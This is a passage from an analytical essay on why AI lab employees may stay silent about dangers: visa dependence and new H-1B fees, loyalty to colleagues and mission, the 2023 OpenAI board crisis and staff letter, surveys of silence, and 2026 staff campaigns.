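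If the proposal had already been law, the imagined researcher would have had to leave on 4 December. The rival could still have hired her in January, but she would have had to wait abroad for the petition, a visa interview and permission to re-enter. Anyone thinking of reporting a danger would have to assume that dismissal meant leaving home at once.

The new H-1B fees matter less to her. The $100,000 fee that President Trump imposed in 2025 applied to workers whom companies hired from outside the US. A federal judge struck it down as an illegal tax, according to Accounting Today's *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). By the time of the ruling in June 2026, about 70 employers had paid the fee on 85 applications, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026). In August the government proposed a replacement, which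 it could finalise by the end of the year.

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) sets the new charge at $103,265, on petitions that count towards the annual limit (65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees). Someone who already has an H-1B from a lab has normally been counted towards the limit, so her next employer wouldn't have to pay the fee, but a graduate moving from student authorisation to an H-1B still has to be counted. The fee is about two months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. A lab could easily afford that, but a start-up willing to hire a critic might not be able to. Some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit, so they could hire a critic without paying the fee.

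The government has also suspended some companies from the labour certification programme, known as PERM. On 8 October 2026 it stopped new and pending applications from Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCLTech and Capgemini, according to Tech Times UK's *US Tech Workers Could Be Big Winners From Trump's Foreign Worker Crackdown* (2026). The list includes Microsoft, which trains its own AI models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

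Cognizant's suspension had come earlier. The Week's *US suspends Cognizant from filing green cards* (2026) noted that it did not immediately affect workers who already had certifications. Outlook Business' *Cognizant caught in crosshairs as US freezes its green card filings* explains that a suspension doesn't by itself stop a company's H-1B petitions either. It can still put pressure on people near the end of their six years on an H-1B, who may need a green card application under way to extend it.

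These suspensions can be temporary. The U.S. Department of Labor set a 180-day suspension for Cloudera, a software company, over allegations that it discriminated against American applicants (*US departments of Labor, Justice announce enforcement actions against Cloudera Inc*). But even companies in good standing face delays. The department had 120,429 applications waiting on 30 June 2026 (*Permanent Employment Program Selected Statistics, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Q3*, 2026). At that quarter's pace of 52,601 decisions, clearing them would take about seven months. A worker dismissed while waiting would have to start the process again.

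### How many lab employees depend on a visa

The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). That is about 4% of a workforce of some 5,300, but it isn't the share of staff who depend on a visa today, because some of the 219 will have left the company or received green cards. The number also excludes O-1 holders, recent graduates on student visas and staff on other permits.

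If half of the 219 still worked at Anthropic on an H-1B, and few colleagues had other visas, about 2% of staff would depend on a work visa. If people on other visas outnumbered H-1B holders, the share could approach 10%. These guesses give a range of roughly 100 to 500 people at Anthropic. Applying the same percentages to OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 adds 80 to 400. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, estimated that about 8% of Twitter's staff held H-1Bs in 2022, so the upper half of the range is plausible.

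Figures for other labs are incomplete. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that OpenAI had sought more than 80 H-1B visas in about a year. Government figures for Google don't separate out Google DeepMind, much of whose staff is in London anyway.

Many AI researchers in the US are foreign-born, but not all of them depend on a work visa. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the US. Someone who took a first degree in China may since have become an American citizen, obtained a green card or married an American. A foreign-born citizen who loses her job keeps the right to live in the US.

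Even a small share of staff on work visas could matter, because only a few people may know about a danger. If three people on a team of five needed the lab's sponsorship, the company-wide average would be a poor guide to who on that team was free to speak. No lab publishes the visa status of its safety staff.

### Pressure from the employer and from the government

An employer can put pressure on a visa holder without firing her. It can postpone her green card paperwork, decline to extend her visa or tell her that sponsorship is under review. An employer may also take such steps for ordinary business reasons. *Is America losing Indian talent?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that IBM is ending sponsorship for most positions in its largest division, and that affected staff must consider moving abroad or leaving by the end of the year. If a lab refused to sponsor a critic's green card, she would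 have trouble showing that her warning was the reason.

The government can make trouble for her even if her employer supports everything she says. In the October 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list many remote risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that officials have done this. But Anthropic had reason to worry. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to lift limits on certain military uses, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in response.

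An employer and the government can react in opposite ways to the same warning. A researcher who revealed that Anthropic had faked a safety test would anger her managers, but officials already fighting the company might welcome the disclosure. If she instead called for tougher AI regulation, her managers might agree with her while the administration did not. An employer's promise not to retaliate would protect her only in the first case.

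Public warnings carry a particular risk for people who have to renew a visa abroad. Since 2025 the State Department has reviewed the online presence of all H-1B applicants and their dependants, and has told them to make their social media profiles public, as Rahman reports. The department says it is looking for people who are ineligible to enter, including security threats. There is no public evidence that it has refused anyone a visa for posting about AI risk. But a cautious researcher might delete a post or decline a press interview before a trip home, since American courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal.

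Government pressure could also affect employees who don't need a visa. A citizen might stay out of a political argument for fear that officials would punish her colleagues. This is plausible, but nobody has documented it at a lab.

A supportive employer can reduce the harm of an immigration refusal. In April 2025 the government refused a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and had lived in the US for 12 years. OpenAI suggested that faulty paperwork might explain the refusal. Chen planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver, which a researcher it had just fired could not have done.

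### Whether visa status changes behaviour

The most relevant research on skilled workers is about changing jobs. In *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used a large survey of American college graduates and found that temporary visa holders changed employers voluntarily about as often as similar natives. This is evidence against the idea that a visa ties people to one company. However, visa holders' moves increased sharply when they obtained permanent residence, apparently because some had wanted to leave earlier and had waited.

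Briggs Depew, Peter Norlander and Todd Sørensen likewise found that visa workers at six large Indian technology companies moved between employers a good deal, and that this movement varied with the economy. A visa holder may therefore depend on her employer only mildly while rivals are hiring, as AI labs are now, but heavily in a slump.

These studies cover people much like lab staff, but they track moves to better jobs, which carry less risk than reporting an employer. A worker who changes jobs arranges a new sponsor before she leaves, and may part with her managers on good terms. If she warns instead, she may lose her job before she has another offer, and other employers may hesitate to hire her. The jump in job changes after permanent residence suggests that immigration status affects risky decisions, but it can't show how many of those decisions would have been warnings.

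Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson studied complaints directly in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, using the gradual rollout of Secure Communities, a programme that checked the fingerprints of people in local jails against immigration records. As the programme reached more counties, complaints to safety regulators about workplaces with Hispanic workers fell, while injuries at those workplaces rose. The workplaces had evidently not become safer, so fear of immigration enforcement is a natural explanation for the drop in complaints.

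However, many of the people frightened by Secure Communities had no legal status, or had relatives without it, and some worked in dangerous manual jobs. A researcher with a valid visa and a company-paid immigration lawyer is in a far stronger position. The study is better evidence of the government's power to silence workers than of an employer's power to do so.

In November 2022, after buying Twitter and dismissing about half its staff, Elon Musk told the remaining employees to commit to an "extremely hardcore" workplace or leave with three months' severance pay. Former employees said that some colleagues stayed because they needed the company to sponsor their visas. Unlike citizens, visa holders who left could lose permission to stay in the country before the severance pay ran out.

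Nobody published how many visa holders stayed compared with other staff, so the accounts don't show how strong the effect was. They also describe workers who put up with a new owner's demands, and nobody suggested that these workers were hiding a danger. Someone willing to work long hours to keep a visa might still report a serious risk.

There is no documented case of a frontier lab employee withholding a warning because of a visa. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since someone who feared losing their status would be unlikely to tell a reporter while they still held it. The nearest public account comes from Yash Sharma, a Google software engineer who spent six years on an H-1B and called the US a "golden prison". He was about to move to Britain on a Global Talent visa without a job offer. But Sharma was talking about his chances of settling permanently, and Chowdhury doesn't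 report that he had kept quiet about anything at work.

A lab could use its own records to test whether dependence on a visa keeps employees from raising safety concerns. It could compare how often employees raised concerns before and after they received green cards, much as Hunt and Xie did with job changes, and how often colleagues of similar seniority did so over the same years. A rise among the new residents alone would suggest that their visas had deterred them. An outside body would need to handle the data, because few visa holders would want their employer to match their complaints to their immigration files.

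### Protection for visa holders

The whistleblower laws that cover lab staff generally protect foreign employees as well as citizens. They forbid a lab from firing someone for whistleblowing, but they don't extend the visa of an employee who is fired anyway.

A federal provision for H-1B whistleblowers forbids employers to punish workers who report breaches of the H-1B rules, such as underpayment. Immigration officials may also excuse a gap in status that results from such retaliation. The provision would not cover a researcher who reported that her lab's model could help build a biological weapon.

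California forbids employers to threaten to contact immigration authorities because a worker has used her rights under the state's Labor Code, including the right to make a protected disclosure. If a manager told a researcher to think about her visa before calling the attorney general, the remark could be strong evidence in her favor. But the law doesn't stop an employer from reporting a genuine end of employment to immigration officials, because federal rules require that report.

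Beri and Baker suggest granting S visas to international AI whistleblowers. The government gives these visas to people who help it with criminal or terrorism investigations, and can issue no more than 250 a year. Beri and Baker mainly have in mind people outside the US, such as someone who knows about chips smuggled past American export controls. The S visa as it stands is a poor fit for a dismissed lab researcher. A law enforcement agency has to request it, and there may be no crime to investigate if the danger she reported was legal. Congress could create a version for serious AI risks, but someone who feared the government would have to trust it with her application.

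A simpler change would let a worker stay, with permission to work for anyone, while an agency or court considered a credible retaliation claim. Officials would need to screen claims quickly to discourage people from filing only to gain time. They could limit the extension to a year and end it if the claim failed. This would help a researcher even if she never won, because she could look for work at the same pace as her citizen colleagues. The current administration is moving away from protections like this.

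Labs could do a lot without a new law. A lab could pay for an independent immigration lawyer for each sponsored employee, and help those who qualify to apply for green cards in their own names soon after they join. It could also promise that if it decides to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern, it will keep her on the payroll for six months unless an outside reviewer finds serious misconduct. At Anthropic's median pay, including equity, that would cost about $280,000 a person. Her lawyer would need to confirm that paid leave counts as employment for visa purposes, since officials might count the 60-day grace period from the day she stopped working.

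## Loyalty to colleagues and to the company's mission

An employee may keep quiet about a danger because she likes her colleagues or believes in what they are building, even if she has savings, a secure right to stay in the country and a job offer from a rival. In the earlier model, these feelings raise C, the burden she bears even if nobody retaliates. They can also reduce the value she places on warning, if she thinks a warning would make the world less safe.

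An employee may hesitate to report that a teammate skipped a safety test, because he could be fired and she remembers the nights he stayed late to help her. Going to the board about the chief executive may feel like betraying the person who hired her. An employee who likes neither her teammate nor the chief executive might still stay silent out of loyalty to the mission, because she thinks her company must stay ahead of rivals that would take less care.

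### The argument that a safer lab must not be weakened

Loyalty to a mission has particular force at labs founded for safety. Altman testified in 2026 that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control human-level AI, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Seven of OpenAI's leaders later left to found Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company. An employee at either might reason as follows:

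1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whatever this company does.
2. The world will be safer if a careful company gets there first.
3. This company is more careful than the rivals that would overtake it.
4. A warning would cost this company money, staff or time, and rivals would gain.
5. The rivals' gain would do more harm than the warning would do good.

She concludes that she should keep quiet. Her argument has some merit, since a scandal could send customers and researchers to a company with no safety team.

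The claim that someone will build the technology anyway becomes truer as more labs act on it, because each lab's progress pushes the others to hurry. Having a careful lab in the lead helps only if that lab stays careful when slowing down would let a rival catch up.

Employees are badly placed to judge whether their own company is the careful one. They know their colleagues' good intentions but see rivals mostly from outside, and their shares are worth more if their company wins. Daniel Kokotajlo described this as groupthink in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), saying that labs conclude it is good for humanity for them to win because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Staff at several labs may each believe that theirs is the safest, and most of them must be wrong. An employee who finds a danger, such as a bad test result that her managers hid, also has evidence that her company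 is less careful than she thought.

The claimed harm from a warning depends on who hears it. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 60% chance of building powerful AI first, and that the risk of disaster is 10% if it does and 20% if a rival does. Suppose also that fixing a problem an employee found would cut the company's own risk to 9%.

| What she does | Chance her company is first | Overall risk of disaster |
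|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 60% | 14% |
| Reports in confidence, and the company fixes the problem without losing time | 60% | 13.4% |
| Warns publicly, costing the company 5 points of its chance | 55% | 13.95% |
| Warns publicly, costing it 10 points | 50% | 14.5% |

On these numbers, a confidential report clearly helps, while a public warning makes almost no difference or does harm. The argument therefore supports choosing carefully how to report, but it is a poor reason to tell nobody. It is most persuasive for an employee whose managers have already ignored her, because she may have no confidential options left.

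### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

Psychologists have tested whether loyalty makes people less willing to report wrongdoing. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) first asked 83 online workers how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, willingness averaged 5.32 when the offender was a stranger, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

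The researchers then tried to change people's priorities by randomly assigning 142 people to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. The fairness group scored 4.98 on willingness to report and the loyalty group 4.47. The essays had the largest effect when the offender was a friend or relative, and no clear effect when the offender was a stranger. In a repeat with 151 people, the fairness group scored 4.67 and the loyalty group 4.30.

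Another 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness 7.98 out of 10 as a reason for their decision and loyalty 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated loyalty 7.55 and fairness 4.51.

The last experiment came closest to real reporting. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw a sloppy piece of typing, supposedly by an earlier participant. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing than those who wrote about loyalty to say that he had broken the rules and that the researchers should block him from future work (4.36 against 3.72 out of seven).

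Participants in the experiments lost nothing by reporting a stranger's typing, and those who had just written in praise of fairness may have wanted to seem consistent. The experiments show that loyalty can affect a decision to report, but not how much loyalty matters when a job or a friendship is at stake.

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 had told nobody. Each extra point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, was associated with 12% lower odds of reporting, which for an average employee would lower the chance from about 57% to 54%. The link was even weaker after the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and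 what it cost. Concern for people outside the organisation had a stronger link to reporting, with 32% higher odds per point.

Fear of reprisal did not predict who had reported. This is evidence against fear explaining most silence, though federal staff have stronger job protection than lab staff. However, employees who cared more about anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported, which may reflect fear. The loyalty questions covered damage to relationships with co-workers, so they partly measured what people feared for themselves. People may also have adjusted their stated values to fit what they had already done.

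In a follow-up with 150 workers, loyalty was the strongest predictor of whether they said they would report. Yet when the same workers rated 14 possible influences on such decisions, loyalty came eleventh. An employee who stays silent out of loyalty may therefore believe, and tell others, that she has a different reason.

### Leaving, speaking and doubting alone

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave, or stay and try to change it. Loyalty makes leaving harder, so people who care about the organisation stay and have a reason to speak up. Their complaints have the most influence when leaders think those members might leave if ignored.

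Hirschman also saw that loyalty can keep people in an organisation too long. If the organisation's failures will harm everyone, a member can't escape them by leaving, and she may stay because she fears things would get worse without her. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. A safety researcher can likewise tell herself that her replacement would care less. She may be right, but she could use the same reason to stay no matter how often the company disappointed her.

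Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo told Goldman. He did not describe the departures as a protest. He had considered leaving before November 2023 and regretted not leaving then.

Employees who stay often keep their concerns to themselves. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, 85% recalled feeling unable to raise some concern with a boss. They mentioned fear of being seen as a troublemaker or of damaging a relationship slightly more often than fear of punishment.

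This silence can mislead everyone. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt something but each thinks the others believe it. In a 2005 study of company boards, James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that outside directors at struggling firms underestimated how many fellow directors shared their worries about strategy, which made them less likely to speak. If six of the ten people on a lab's testing team doubt that a model is safe, but each thinks she is the only one, a meeting where nobody objects will seem to confirm that she is alone.

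### Five days at OpenAI

The largest public test of staff loyalty at a frontier lab began with a warning to the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He gave this account under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

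On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Altman testified that the directors wouldn't explain further even to him (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). The directors also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit.

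Over the weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. She had some basis for this in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever opposed the idea and said the others were more receptive, but the talks soon ended. An employee who had never distinguished the mission from the company would probably have found Toner's answer outrageous.

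Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. On Monday hundreds of employees sent the directors a letter telling them to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. The signers said they might otherwise follow the two men to Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (Good Morning America, 2023) counted at least 725 signatures from about 770 staff. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), the total later passed 750, which is about 97% of the staff.

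The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the directors were at first prepared to find out whether staff would really quit. But employees had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides, and on Monday he apologised publicly and signed their letter. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had voted to remove him.

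### How the letter gathered names

Before the letter appeared, hundreds of employees had posted hearts in support of Altman or the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". An employee later told Business Insider that a group of long-serving staff, who had the most equity at stake, drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. In text messages shown at the trial, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the letter to the board.

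Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not sign. He agreed that the directors should go, but objected that the letter didn't ask for independent replacements. He has also said there was pressure to sign. OpenAI fired him five months later, citing a leak. Mowshowitz suggests that other staff might have drawn conclusions from what happened to people who didn't sign, but acknowledges that the non-signers may have left because they disliked the company's direction.

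This kind of pressure grows as more people sign. Suppose 250 of the 770 staff strongly want Altman back, another 250 will sign once they see 200 names, 200 more will sign once they see 400, and 70 will never sign. The letter ends up with 700 signatures, although only 250 people would have signed without seeing other names. An anonymous vote on the Sunday could have shown how much of the support was firm.

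At least two signers, Murati and Sutskever, had serious doubts about Altman and had supplied the board's evidence against him. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed within hours of her last messages to Altman. In her testimony, Murati stood by her criticisms and said the problems continued after Altman came back.

### Why so many signed

Money was an obvious reason, because OpenAI was about to hold a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion. The previous offer, earlier in 2023, valued it at roughly $27 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. Equity worth $1 million at the old price was worth about $3.2 million at the new one, and might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

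Some employees later admitted to Business Insider that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic, and that they had worried about losing money by going there (cited in DailyAI, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, 2023). One said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

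Money probably doesn't explain every signature. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time of the earlier sale, so nearly half the November staff had joined within the year. They can't have had much vested equity, though they could still lose equity that hadn't vested. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth.

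Staff had reason to distrust the board, given what they knew. Toner gave no detailed public explanation until May 2024, when she said that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). Even Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, couldn't get clear answers at the time and described the affair as "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Nadella was not neutral, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but Sutskever also came to think that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. He admitted that he had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the people involved.

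After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal for OpenAI's board. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

The best-known signers said under oath that they signed because they feared OpenAI would collapse. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Murati said the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Each colleague who threatened to leave made a collapse more likely, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign.

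Many employees surely also liked Altman or agreed with him about the company's direction. Platformer took the revolt as a sign that most staff preferred to work at a conventional start-up. Some visa holders may have worried about losing their sponsor, but signers have said little publicly to suggest this.

Distrust of the board and fear that the company would collapse are the best-documented motives for signing the letter, and the pending sale very probably strengthened both. Personal loyalty to Altman is harder to isolate, because employees who distrusted him had the same reasons to save the company. The letter is therefore weak evidence that lab staff would hide a danger for their leader's sake, especially since few of the signers knew what the board had against him.

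Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, both published in 2025, later described the part that Sutskever and Murati had played in the crisis, and the trial in 2026 put their testimony on record. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, adding that Murati didn't realise "she was the wind". If staff had known that their interim chief executive shared some of the board's concerns, some might have waited for an explanation before signing.

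Sutskever misjudged his colleagues as well. Hagey had written that Sutskever expected them to cheer, but he testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He had reported his concerns to people with the power to act on them, and they did. Their decision still failed within days, because the staff had heard nothing that would make them accept it. Musk lost his case, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class*, but the jury was deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged him, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman.

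### When loyalty helps people speak

Loyalty can make a team more candid. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital units and found that the better-led, more open units reported more errors, apparently because nurses there felt safe admitting mistakes. An engineer who trusts her teammates may likewise tell them about a failed test before she knows whether it was her fault.

Loyalty also discourages reckless leaks. An employee who cares about her company has a reason to go to a manager or the board before a reporter, and to leave out technical details that could help someone steal or misuse a model. In the federal survey, whistleblowers who thought their organisation was fair were more likely to have reported only internally. A company that wants to hear bad news first can therefore gain a lot by treating people fairly.

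Colleagues who act together can dissent and still be loyal to one another. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, in the company's early years, considered raising money by playing national governments off against each other. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. A former colleague recalled that the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of provoking a conflict between great powers.

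In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them be heard in Musk's case (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Former staff also wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the company's plan to become a conventional business (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said its nonprofit parent would stay in control, though it is unclear how much the former employees influenced that decision. Current staff at several labs organised their own campaigns in 2026.

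Warning as a group feels less like a betrayal, and members learn that others shared their doubts. A company also has a harder time dismissing twelve people than one colleague it can call difficult. But the November 2023 letter shows that a group can put the same pressure to be loyal on people who disagree with it.

An employee may also feel loyal to more than her team. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, and van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that people may find it easier to report wrongdoing when something reminds them of the wider groups they belong to. Labs founded for safety already appeal to this wider loyalty in their mission statements. Before a major launch, a lab could ask everyone who tested the model to say anonymously whether they think it is safe to release, and show the whole team the result. An employee with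 doubts would then learn how many colleagues shared them before deciding whether speaking up would let the team down.

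## What surveys and staff behaviour show

Shares, careers, visas and loyalty all give lab employees reasons not to warn others about a danger. Few people have asked employees whether they stay silent, and no published survey appears to have used a random sample of lab staff.

### What staff have told interviewers

Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department hired to study AI risks, interviewed more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report published in March 2024. Gladstone quoted some of the lab employees' private concerns without naming them or their employers. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), one person described what the report called a "lax approach to safety". Another feared that their lab could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon.

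Gladstone's chief executive told Perrigo that many of these people thought they would lose their say in later decisions if they went public. That is a real drawback of warning, but it differs from the fear of losing a job or shares. People who agree to discuss catastrophic risk with a consultant are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that runs the Third Opinion advice service, has surveyed lab staff directly. It made a separate survey link for each AI company, spread the links through its network and by contacting people directly, and later added a public call for responses. It collected no names. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in 2025 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

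- 55% worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None were confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

These answers show more ignorance than fear. An employee who has never heard of her company's policy can't have judged it unsafe to use. Some respondents did express fear in their comments, which Koch rephrased before sharing. One expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Others thought their only option in a serious case was to go straight to a journalist.

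The survey reached the right kind of people, but its percentages could be misleading. 55% could mean eleven people out of twenty, and unanimous distrust of the government is more likely in a small or like-minded group. People in a whistleblowing charity's network probably worry more about AI than their colleagues do. They probably also know more about whistleblowing, so the survey probably overstates how much the average employee knows. California has since required large developers to tell staff about their rights, so awareness may have improved.

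AIWI has begun another survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels staff know. The survey also includes trivia that only insiders should know, to keep out impostors. Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer, so it may not be possible to compare labs.

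The survey's privacy terms could also put off the people whose answers would be most useful. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

### The figure of 82%

In a survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*), and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of blacklisting and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

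These reasons closely match the pressures on lab staff, but the survey may not cover people at frontier labs. "AI workers" could include someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. The percentages alone don't show how many people answered, how Movchan found them or whether any of them worked at a frontier lab, and the 82% can't be applied to those labs without that information. An agency that sells marketing also benefits from a striking headline, although that doesn't make the numbers false.

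The question's wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. It counts workers as silent whether they let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy or hid a dangerous test result. It also counts someone who said nothing in a meeting but told her manager an hour later. The question covers only silence caused by professional risk, so it can't show how often people stay quiet for other reasons. If the 42% who feared blacklisting are a share of only those who had kept quiet, the figure for all respondents is about 34%.

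The survey suggests that some people who work with AI will say they fear for their careers and equity. It can't be used to estimate how many lab employees stay silent.

### The staff campaigns of 2026

Many lab employees spoke openly in 2026. In February, Google and OpenAI staff published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The staff wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this worked "only if none of us know where the others stand".

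By the evening of 26 February the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By the time Engadget reported on it, it had more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The organisers checked that signers were current employees but let them withhold their names.

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* drew many more signatures, with more than 1,200 the day after it appeared (Fortune, 2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic introduced himself as a foreign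 national and called an American-backed effort "existential". His visa status isn't public, but being foreign did not keep him from commenting on US policy.

Researchers also won arguments inside their companies. Curi reports that OpenAI staff say they helped turn the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the pace of its technological progress drives its policy. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company, which at least suggests that outsiders noticed their influence.

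The most sought-after of these researchers had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. The earlier model of what employees lose by speaking out would predict that people with so little to lose speak first. But these researchers also understand the technology best and have the largest audiences, which could explain their prominence just as well.

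### Names on letters

The number of signers who hide their names is a rough measure of how risky they think signing is. The table compares the current employees who signed each of three letters.

| Letter | What it asked for | Management's position | Current staff who withheld their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Labs to allow criticism and not punish it | OpenAI defended its record | 4 of 5 |
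| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse Pentagon demands | Both were negotiating with the Pentagon | About half of 450 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government to support tools for pacing AI | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | 267 of 1,134 |

The July figures come from a copy of the public list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, made on the day the statement appeared. Only 24% of those signers were anonymous, so staff were more willing to give their names when their bosses agreed with them, as one would expect if they feared their employers.

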